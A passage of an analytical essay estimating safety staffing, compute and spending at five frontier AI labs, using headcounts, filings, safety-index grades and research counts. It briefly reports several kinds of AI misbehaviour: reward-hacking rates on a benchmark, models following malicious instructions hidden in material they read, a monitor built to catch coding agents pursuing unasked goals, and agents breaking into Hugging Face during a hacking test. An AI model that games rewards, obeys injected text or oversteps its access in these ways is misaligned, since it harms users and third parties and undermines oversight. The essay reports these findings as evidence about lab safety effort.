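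It was also unclear which work the promise covered. The announcement was about controlling superintelligence, although it also said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. In an August 2024 post reproduced by NDTV, Altman described the promise as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". Under that wording, OpenAI could count computing power used on ordinary product filters.

### Two invented labs

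Suppose two companies, Lab A and Lab B, have the staff shown below. All the numbers are invented.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5,000 | 6,600 |
| Staff on frontier models | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Safety staff, wide circle | 300 | 200 |
| Safety staff, narrow circle | 100 | 150 |
| Wide circle as a share of all staff | 6% | 3% |
| Narrow circle as a share of all staff | 2% | 2.3% |
| Narrow circle as a share of frontier staff | 4% | 5% |

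Lab A could truthfully advertise a safety share twice as large as Lab B's even if, among the people building each lab's most powerful models, a larger share at Lab B work on preventing catastrophe.

Changing the definition of safety work reverses the order here, since Lab B leads on the narrow count whichever denominator we use. Changing the denominator can also reverse the order. If 4,000 of Lab B's staff worked on frontier models instead of 3,000, its narrow share of frontier staff would fall to 3.75%, behind Lab A, though it would still lead as a share of all staff.

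The wide circle count includes privacy lawyers and policy staff, but the frontier staff count doesn't. Dividing the first by the second therefore doesn't give a share of anything, and the 12% it produces for Lab A is misleading.

### Whether a delay is spending

Companies sometimes hold back a finished model or stop training one because they are worried about safety. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Such a delay can cost a company more than its safety team does, even though it adds no safety staff.

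The argument for precaution also applies to delaying a release. Suppose a new model would bring Lab A an extra $200 million a month. Holding it back for two months would cost up to $400 million, which is four times the annual payroll of the lab's 100 narrow-circle researchers if each costs $1 million a year. Leaving the delay out of safety spending could mean missing the company's largest sacrifice for safety.

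The main objection is that outsiders can't tell what a delay cost or why it happened. They don't know when the company would otherwise have released the model. A model may be late because it performed badly or because the company was short of chips, and "safety" is a more flattering explanation than either. Some of the revenue may also be delayed rather than lost.

The cost of halting a training run is even harder to estimate, because the company can use the chips for something else. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A company in that position could stop a training run and sell the freed capacity the same week. It would still lose out if its next model came out later than a competitor's, but its income might go up in the meantime.

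The cost of a pause also depends on what competitors do. A company that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if they all stop, it mostly postpones its sales. Anthropic has endorsed a pause that depends on rivals stopping too, which would be the cheaper kind, and thezvi finds the same condition in Anthropic's prospectus.

I think delays made for safety shouldn't count toward the safety share, even though they lose the company time and revenue. Adding those losses to spending on researchers and chips would require guessing when the model would otherwise have been released. Any extra testing during a delay is already counted under staff and computing power. Delays are better treated as separate evidence, and a delayed release is usually stronger evidence than a halted training run because the company has already paid for the model.

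### The measure that would fit best

The best single measure would be the share of a company's computing power for frontier research and training that goes to the narrow circle over a full year. It would leave out the chips that serve customers, since their number depends mostly on sales.

Computing power has an advantage over staff as a measure of what a leader wants, because senior managers allocate it directly and often. According to Kahn, senior managers at OpenAI reassessed the computing budget every quarter and turned down the Superalignment team's requests for more. The size of a safety team is less informative because it depends partly on how many researchers want to join. A comparison should still include both the staff share and the computing share, because a company that favours theory or interpretability may need relatively few chips. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers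 can improve interpretability techniques without using the largest models.

None of the five companies publishes this measure. When the Future of Life Institute asked for the number of technical staff on safety teams, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. In a 2024 letter posted on the website of Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its 20% promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing power it was giving to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise, so the second question did not apply.

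Some of the reasons are practical. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that power between training, research and customers (Tom's Hardware). To produce a safety figure, it would also have to separate safety research from other research, and one experiment may serve both. Publishing the split could also show competitors how much computing power goes into the next model.

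A company would also have little to gain by being the first to report its spending under a narrow definition. Without an agreed definition, its rivals could report figures based on a broader one and look more careful. Lab A, for instance, would have to replace its 6% with 4%, which would put it behind Lab B.

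## Known safety staff, computing power and money at each company

Headcount should be the easiest safety figure for a company to publish, because most managers know roughly how many people work for them. Reporting computing power for safety requires working out which experiments the chips were running. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked each company for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on its safety teams. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer outside the five companies covered here, gave a number, "10+".

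Z.ai's safety staff work in a Safety Center that builds filters and defends the company's products against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The only number in the survey is therefore for safeguards work.

OpenAI named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment, and listed eight subteams and projects under them. These include interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities and "anti-scheming" (stopping models from secretly pursuing goals of their own). Anthropic named four teams and added "and more". Meta named two, one of which handles preparedness, alignment and red teaming (attacking the company's own models to find their weaknesses). Google DeepMind returned the survey, but the published table has no answer from it to this question. xAI didn't return the survey.

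Team names don't help much in ranking the companies without team sizes. OpenAI's eight groups would have 40 safety researchers in total at five people each, or 400 at 50 each.

### Olson's count of 373 people

The labs also declined to give staff numbers to Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. In her March 2026 column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, she reports that Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so at most 3.4% worked full time on safety. The count left out Meta.

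Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined that work broadly, including keeping AI tools secure and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Some of the 373 may therefore not be regular employees, and many probably do work that a company would want even if it weren't worried about extinction.

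The method probably also missed some relevant staff at each firm, as Olson acknowledges. Glass.ai may be unable to connect researchers with safety if they have no public profile, or if their profile says only "member of technical staff". The broad definition inflates the total and the missing people reduce it, so we can't tell whether 373 is too high or too low. The errors may also differ between companies, because employees at some labs are probably more open about their work than those at others.

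OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said Glass.ai's count of 119 people there "materially understates" the true figure because its safety work is spread across all its main teams. That's a reasonable objection to a search of job titles, but the Future of Life Institute had dealt with the same problem by asking companies to count each person once, under their main team, and Anthropic didn't give a number on that basis either.

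Olson also argues that the labs' publicity is out of proportion to their staffing. One person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that sets out how Anthropic's Claude should behave, and about a dozen people at DeepMind did most of the protein-folding work that won Hassabis a Nobel Prize. But the DeepMind example also shows that a tiny team can achieve a great deal, so a small headcount is better evidence that a company has chosen to spend little than that its researchers will accomplish little.

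*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an earlier forum post from 2025, estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety worldwide, 30 of them at Google DeepMind. Its figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

One reader asked why the lists included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, which also have safety or governance teams. The post's author agreed to add more frontier labs and conceded that some of the figures for policy organisations might be too high. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Glass.ai counted many people whom the post's narrower definition would exclude. Combining them would give the misleading result that the four labs in Olson's count employ more than half of the world's technical safety researchers.

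### Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed more than the others because it had to file a prospectus, but the public figures don't include its safety budget. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that headcount grew by about 170% in the year to 30 September 2026, so the company went from just under 2,000 employees to 5,300.

Olson's count came almost exactly halfway between those two dates. If Glass.ai was right about the 119 safety staff, they made up between 2.2% of Anthropic's workforce, using the later headcount, and 6.1%, using the earlier one. If the workforce grew at a steady percentage rate, Anthropic would have had about 3,200 employees in March 2026, and the 119 would have been 3.7% of them.

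The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 safety staff from the total of 373 leaves 254 at the other three companies. If Anthropic had 3,200 of the 11,000 employees, the others had about 7,800, so about 3.3% of their combined staff worked on safety. Anthropic's share would be less than half a percentage point higher, and that lead would disappear if Anthropic already had more than about 3,500 employees in March.

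An undercount could change this a lot. For a 10% safety share, Anthropic would have needed about 320 safety staff in March, nearly three times as many as Glass.ai found. Anthropic's objection could fit an undercount that large or one of 20 or 30 people.

Staff counts also leave out the work Claude does. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that by April 2026 Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic uses Claude to run experiments, write code and automate evaluations and safety audits, so some of its safety work needs fewer people than it did a year ago. Claude also speeds up building more powerful models, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its Claude use goes to that and how much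 to safety.

List prices overstate what this internal use costs Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that the company keeps an estimated 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, so $100 of Claude at list price may cost it only about $15 to provide.

#### Computing power

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and the company's internal use of Claude. That is what remains after subtracting $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for serving free users.

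The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about $1.2 billion. Anthropic's safety researchers would therefore have needed about five times as much computing power as they had a year earlier to keep the same share.

The $5.93 billion includes any spending on computing power for safety research, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how much that was. The safety share could plausibly be anywhere from a negligible amount to several hundred million dollars. If it was 1%, it would be about $59 million in six months, roughly the cost of employing 119 people for that time at $1 million a year each. If it was 10%, it would be $593 million, about ten times the cost of those people. Headcount is therefore a poor guide to total safety spending.

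The pool is also broader than the ideal denominator. It includes ordinary office work, such as Claude helping the sales team, and the training of new models. Without that work, safety research's share would be somewhat higher.

Spending rose even faster after June. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion (329%) higher than a year earlier. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, so the company spent nearly $10 billion between July and September, more than in the first half of the year. If a safety team's computing budget had stayed fixed in dollars, its share would have fallen by more than half in that quarter.

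The filing may be most useful for estimating how much revenue Anthropic gives up when it assigns chips to safety research. Anthropic has more demand than chips, and in the first half of 2026 it earned nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar of computing power it used for paying customers. An experiment that used $10 million of computing power could therefore have cost it about $68 million in sales. That is an upper limit, since it assumes that Anthropic could have sold all the freed capacity at the average rate. Using chips to train the next model gives up sales in the same way.

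#### Money and shares

Cash is much less scarce. According to thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion. It also expected to receive $84.6 billion after fees from its share sale and a private placement, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Hiring 300 more safety researchers at $1 million a year each would use about 0.2% of that $131 billion each year. If Anthropic wants a larger safety team, the obstacle is probably a shortage of chips or suitable people.

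Most of the money will go to computing power. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, substantially all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 (Observer). The commitments fix how much computing power the company must pay for over many years, but the company can still decide how to use it.

Anthropic estimates in the filing that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service, Mint reports. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that's $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, so strict enforcement would have been expensive. But according to Mint, the violators probably include rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers. Cutting off a competitor would be good business whatever Amodei believes about catastrophe, so this revenue is weak evidence about his priorities.

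### OpenAI

*Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short commentary on Olson's column, gives the only available figure for OpenAI's safety staff, about 200, but cites no source. The figure is consistent with Glass.ai's count of 254 people across the three labs other than Anthropic, though the two counts may use different definitions.

The share is harder to estimate because OpenAI is growing quickly. Three days after Olson's column appeared, news outlets reported that the company planned to nearly double its headcount during 2026 (Mentat). A safety team of 200 would have to grow to nearly 400 to keep the same share.

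Recent departures have had little effect on the total. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson resigned. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major model, and he said that the companies building AI weren't being nearly careful enough. The four would be 2% of a safety staff of 200. But replacing them would not necessarily fix the problem Robinson described, which he thought was mainly cultural.

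#### The 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the researcher Jan Leike ran the team. Within a year, both had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Olson adds that OpenAI deleted the word "safely" from its mission statement.

The team never got close to that share, according to Kahn's sources. But Altman reads the promise as company-wide, so OpenAI could still reach 20% by adding up the computing power that many other teams use, even if it refused chips to this one.

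OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured but didn't publish the total, so outsiders can't check whether it has reached that share. The four-year period doesn't end until July 2027, so OpenAI technically still has time.

OpenAI uses computing power for at least one safety measure that would not show up in a staff count. It told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable reasoning models monitors its internal coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. The monitor reads each agent's full conversation and reports behaviour that may conflict with what the user wanted or with company policy. This belongs in the narrow circle because its purpose is to catch a model pursuing goals that nobody gave it. It may be expensive, since the monitor runs at its highest reasoning setting and has more to read as the number of agents grows. OpenAI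 gave no figure for the cost.

Some people who do safety work inside the companies may not be on the payroll. Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within a company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. OpenAI has also taken some on, though his post *AI #195* calls them only "somewhat embedded". These testers could catch a dangerous model before release, but they cost a company much less than a research team, and perhaps nothing.

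#### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The largest sum linked to safety at OpenAI comes from its charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and curing disease and to technical solutions for "AI resilience". On 24 March 2026, the Foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the Foundation to lead the resilience work, which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research.

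When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI whether it had a plan for controlling very advanced AI, the company included the Foundation's $25 billion in its answer. Counting that money as OpenAI's safety budget would be a mistake.

When the OpenAI Foundation sells some of its OpenAI shares to pay for research, the sale doesn't take chips away from the company's next model or add staff to its alignment teams. The Foundation could make the same grants even if Altman thought the odds of catastrophe were zero.

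We also don't know how much of the money will go to safety. The $25 billion covers both areas, and OpenAI didn't say how the Foundation would divide it. Only $1 billion, or 4%, has a deadline, and AI resilience is a core focus of that sum but may not receive all of it. Even if it did, it would receive in a year about what Anthropic spent each month on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

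A few hundred million dollars in grants could still greatly help independent testers and academic researchers, whose budgets are much smaller than the labs'.

Counting the Foundation's money would also mean counting a similar arrangement at Anthropic, which issued about 847 million shares to a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary (Mint). At the filing's assumed price of $74 a share, they were worth about $63 billion, more than twice the Foundation's commitment. Anthropic's seven founders have also made nonbinding pledges to give away 80% of their own shares. None of this is a safety budget either, because there is no published schedule for spending it on safety.

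OpenAI funds some outside research, including $2 million in grants for studies of AI and mental health, which drew more than 1,000 applications. These grants count as safety spending under a broad definition, but the amount is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has about 4,000 employees, according to Olson, and a spokeswoman told her that an "extensive team" contributed to safety across the company. Glass.ai might have found roughly 50 people there, based on subtracting 119 for Anthropic and Mentat's figures of 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI from the total of 373.

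That would be about 1.3% of its workforce, the lowest share of the three largest labs in the count. But the result depends heavily on the figure for OpenAI. If OpenAI had 150 safety staff instead of 200, Google DeepMind's remainder would double to about 100, and if OpenAI had 250, it would fall to almost zero. A figure of around 50 on a broader definition is believable given the post's estimate of 30 technical researchers in 2025, though that estimate was a guess.

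Dividing by the total workforce may also understate the share of Google DeepMind's staff who work on safety, because the total includes the lab's scientific researchers. If only half of the staff worked on frontier models, 50 safety researchers would be 2.5% of that half.

Google hasn't published how much computing power or money its lab devotes to safety. Alphabet's total spending covers too many other businesses to be useful for calculating safety's share.

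### Meta

No outside estimate of Meta's safety staff is available. Olson's count left the company out, and Meta gave the Future of Life Institute only team names. Meta combines preparedness, red teaming and alignment in one team, which may mean that few people do each job, or may just be how the company prefers to organise its work.

We don't have a headcount of Meta's safety researchers. Even a small team might be a respectable share of the people building its frontier models. If Meta had ten full-time safety researchers, they would be more than 5% of a core group of fewer than 200, but a negligible share of all the engineers at Facebook and Instagram.

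Meta also pays outsiders for some safety work through bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute lists these bounties as one of the company's strengths but doesn't report how much Meta has paid out.

### xAI

xAI is the only one of the five with a reported safety team small enough to fit in a car. Mentat puts the team at two or three people. It doesn't name the original report, so the exact number deserves little confidence, and it may describe the company before SpaceX bought it.

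The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reached a similar conclusion from the public record. Using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, they found no sign of a meaningful safety team or continuing work on existential risk at xAI, and they urged the company to build a substantial team. A company that ignores surveys will probably look worse to reviewers than it is. xAI also did not reply to Olson, although it had an obvious reason to correct such an embarrassing figure if it were badly wrong.

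Even a large error in the reported number of safety staff at xAI would not close the gap with the other labs. Ten times that number would be 20 to 30 people, still far fewer than the 119 that Glass.ai found at Anthropic.

Cost is an unlikely explanation. Three researchers at $1 million each would cost $3 million a year. Anthropic's rent to SpaceX for computing power should reach about $3.1 billion a month (Tom's Hardware), or more than $4 million an hour.

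### The figures side by side

A blank in the table means no figure is available, not that the figure is zero. The confidence column rates how well each figure measures what the second column describes.

| Company | What it measures | Figure | Date | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs, without Meta | Safety staff, broad definition | 373 of more than 11,000 | March 2026 | Olson's column in Mint | Low to moderate |
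| Anthropic | Safety staff, broad definition | 119 | March 2026 | Olson's column in Mint | Low to moderate; the company calls it too low |
| | All staff | About 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | Financial Express | High |
| | Computing power for training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | First half of 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Moderate; an estimate from the filing |
| | Computing power for safety | | | | |
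| OpenAI | Safety staff | About 200 | 2026 | Mentat | Low; no source given |
| | Computing power promised for safety | 20% of what it had secured by July 2023 | Over four years | Olson's column in Mint; Kahn | High for the promise; low for delivery |
| | Money for safety | | | | |
| OpenAI Foundation, a separate charity | Grants, including health | At least $1 billion of $25 billion | Within a year of 24 March 2026 | Future of Life Institute | High for the promise; the safety part is unknown |
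| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | About 50 | March 2026 | Subtraction from the figures above | Very low |
| | All staff | About 4,000 | March 2026 | Olson's column in Mint | Moderate |
| | Computing power or money for safety | | | | |
| Meta | Safety staff | | | | |
| | Computing power or money for safety | | | | |
| xAI | Safety staff | Two or three | 2026 | Mentat | Low for the number; moderate that the team is very small |
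| | Computing power or money for safety | | | | |

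## Stand-ins for a budget: published research, outside grades and delayed models

None of the five companies reports how much computing power it gives to safety, and the staff estimates are rough, so outsiders have looked for signs of spending that are easier to see. A company with more safety researchers should publish more safety research and get better grades from expert reviewers. A company whose leader fears catastrophe should also sometimes hold back a model at its own expense. All three measures can differ between companies for reasons unrelated to their safety budgets.

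### The safety share of published research

Lennart Finke, who has not worked at any of the labs, published *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* in January 2026. He wanted to test a ranking he thought was common among people worried about AI, with Anthropic first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for second, and Meta and xAI below them. He covered only the first three, partly because Meta and xAI don't keep tidy lists of their publications.

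He used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He gave the titles to a small version of Google's Gemini, which estimated the probability that each one was about safety, capabilities (making models more able) or something else. He then rounded each safety probability to 0 or 1, so a title rated 45% likely to be about safety counted as 0.

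Finally, he fitted a continuous regression curve for each company showing how likely a publication was to be about safety at each point in time, with a 90% confidence band.

Anthropic's safety share fell over time, which Finke called a very robust trend and the biggest surprise in the data. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. He was less confident about the ranking than about the trend, because the companies' confidence bands overlapped or nearly did.

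A reader of the copy on the forum LessWrong found that Finke's program hadn't searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place where the company puts many of its safety posts. If, say, Anthropic published 10 safety posts and 20 other posts on its main site in one year, and 15 more safety posts on the alignment blog, the safety share would be 33% on the main site alone but 56% across both. If Anthropic had gradually moved its safety posts to the alignment blog, the measured share would have fallen even if the company was doing more safety research than before.

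Finke accepted the point, published the model's classifications so others could check them, and said he would have to make a second version. His site still carried the original analysis in late June 2026. Until someone repeats the analysis with the missing posts, the decline at Anthropic is weak evidence that the company has cut its safety share.

The objection that the labs publish little of their work on frontier models would also apply to a corrected version, because that work belongs in the denominator. A lab with 90 capabilities researchers who publish nothing and 10 safety researchers who publish everything would have a safety share of 100%. In reply to the objection, Finke said he would have expected successful results to appear after about six months, but the commenter said that frontier labs hardly ever share them.

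A company could therefore lower its measured share just by talking more about its products. Finke suggested that this might have happened at Anthropic, where the people behind Claude Code, its programming tool, may have become more vocal.

The three collections also differ in what they include. Google DeepMind's index lists papers of every kind, while the company blogs feature only selected work, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic. Finke thought Google DeepMind's share was the closest of the three to how its researchers spend their time. He also wrote that safety researchers he knows there report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. A shortage of resources would be evidence about the lab's budget, but strict publishing rules would only hide work the lab had paid for.

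### Counting safety papers

Counting safety papers doesn't require knowing a company's total budget, but it doesn't show what share of that budget goes to safety. For the "Technical AI Safety Research" indicator in its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute used a list of safety publications that Zach Stein-Perlman had compiled up to July 2025, and extended it to the end of May 2026.

The list covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems with the wrong goals. It includes interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result. It leaves out capabilities research, papers on chatbots making things up, and the reports companies publish alongside new models.

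| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's count of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Finke found that safety's share of its publications fell. Anthropic's other publications may have grown even faster, and the alignment blog probably explains some of the difference too. But the growth in safety papers may have stopped. At the pace of the first five months, Anthropic would publish about 19 in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025, although its workforce has more than doubled.

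Google DeepMind published fewer safety papers each year through 2025, then sped up to a pace of about 17 a year. Its total is only six behind Anthropic's, a smaller gap than you would expect from the estimated sizes of their safety staffs.

The paper counts are small enough for chance to matter. If one team at OpenAI had split a project into two papers, the company's 2025 count would have risen by 11%. A paper that two people wrote in a month counts the same as one that needed thousands of chips. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents, which may be expensive, doesn't necessarily produce a paper.

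Based on rough staff estimates and 2025 paper counts, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published about one paper for every six safety staff, while OpenAI published about one for every 22. OpenAI's safety researchers could be less productive, but more likely the figure of 200 staff includes many people who protect products and never write papers, or the company publishes less of its work.

The result is much clearer for xAI, which published no safety papers in more than three years. That is about what one would expect from a team of reportedly two or three people.

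### How the AI Safety Index works

The paper count is one of 37 indicators in the index. For each indicator, staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence from company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, they stopped collecting on 3 June and passed the evidence to a panel of seven outside experts.

The panel includes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed. Other members include governance specialists and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation.

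The indicators fall into six domains. Each expert grades the companies only in the domains they know well, using a fixed description of each letter grade, and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The letters convert to numbers on the scale American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

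| Domain | What the experts look at | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, by staff and outsiders | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | Written rules for handling more dangerous models | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
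| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling very advanced AI | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | Openness about models and risks, stance on regulation | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The overall scores can be compared with those in the previous edition, from Winter 2025, which used evidence up to 8 November 2025.

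| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |

The scores are more useful than the overall letter grades, which can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 for a C+, and the Summer edition lists its grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported OpenAI's grade as a C, the same as Google DeepMind's.

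The changes at the top three companies are too small to mean anything. Two experts left the panel between the editions and one joined, and the Summer edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use. One expert grading slightly more strictly could have caused a fall of 0.03.

Meta and xAI swapped places as the companies answering the survey changed. Of the two, only xAI answered for the Winter edition and only Meta for the Summer edition, according to the Future of Life Institute. Answering gives the experts more evidence to credit and is itself an indicator.

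The survey probably doesn't explain the whole change. Reviewers cited "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous abilities and reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework. Still, xAI may have lost some of its 0.52 points because it didn't fill in the survey, rather than because it hired too few safety researchers.

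### What the grades miss about spending

The index grades safety practices, and many good ones cost little. A company can publish its chatbot's standing instructions or write a policy protecting whistleblowers with a few weeks of work by lawyers and managers. Only two of the 37 indicators, the paper count and support for outside safety researchers, deal directly with research effort.

Dollar figures are available for some companies' support of outside safety research. The Future of Life Institute's index lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives $5 million to $15 million a year to academics, non-profits and independent researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic pays for four-month fellowships mentored by its own researchers, but the index gives no total. The Future of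 Life Institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at Meta or xAI.

These sums are small for companies of this size. The top of Google DeepMind's range would pay for 15 safety researchers at $1 million a year each. A ranking by grants would put Google DeepMind at or near the top and xAI at the bottom, even though Google DeepMind's leader has only called the risk "non-zero" and Musk puts it at up to 20%.

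The grades also overlap with leaders' stated odds. One indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic AI risks, so Amodei's warnings about catastrophe may raise Anthropic's grade without the company spending anything. Another covers whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe.

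The effect is probably small. Each of the two is one of the ten indicators under information sharing, so with equal weights each would count for one-sixtieth of the overall score. But the experts set their own weights and don't publish them, so the exact size of the effect is unknown.

The existential safety domain comes closest to what leaders mean when they give odds of catastrophe, and the companies scored lowest in it. The reviewers found no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These three scored above the rest only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ in this domain, so Anthropic's higher overall score comes mainly from other domains, especially governance.

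None of the companies has published a numerical estimate of how likely its own control measures are to fail, including Anthropic, even though Amodei has given a number for the odds of a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

### Leaders' words and companies' conduct

Reviewers found that public messages about safety from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct. Most of the evidence concerns lobbying and positions on legislation.

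They contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's Hassabis with Google's behaviour as a political force, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a California law that makes frontier developers publish and follow safety frameworks, for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and for its connection to the political fundraising group Leading the Future. Musk personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, while xAI was silent on most policy questions.

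This is good evidence that a leader's statements don't reliably predict what the company does. It is weaker evidence about spending, since a company could fund a large alignment team and still lobby against a law it thought badly written. Musk's case is the most informative because he controls his company and could have had it support the bill, while Hassabis never controlled Google's lobbyists.

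The reviewers didn't make the same criticism of Meta, but that may be because Zuckerberg has said so little about catastrophe that they had few warnings to compare with the company's actions. They credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on policy, though they criticised it over military work and its retreat from a promise to pause.

### Grading the models themselves

Outsiders can also grade how the companies' models behave. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks that it runs itself, so the results don't depend on what companies choose to disclose. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task.

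OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If this benchmark were used as a stand-in for safety spending, Google would rank below xAI, which has almost no safety team.

But Google did best on another benchmark, in which Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that a model had to read and tried up to 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Argon followed the instructions 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. Google's poor result on cheating may therefore have more to do with Gray Swan testing a Flash model, from Google's smaller and cheaper line, than with the lab itself.

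Companies also have commercial reasons to want good results on both benchmarks, since customers don't want to pay for a programming assistant that fakes its results or an office assistant that a stranger's email can take over. The tracker is therefore better evidence of how well a company has made its product than of how much its leader fears extinction.

### Training pauses and delayed releases in 2026

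Three of the five companies held something back in 2026 and gave safety or security as the reason.

OpenAI delayed work on its models several times. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, part of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

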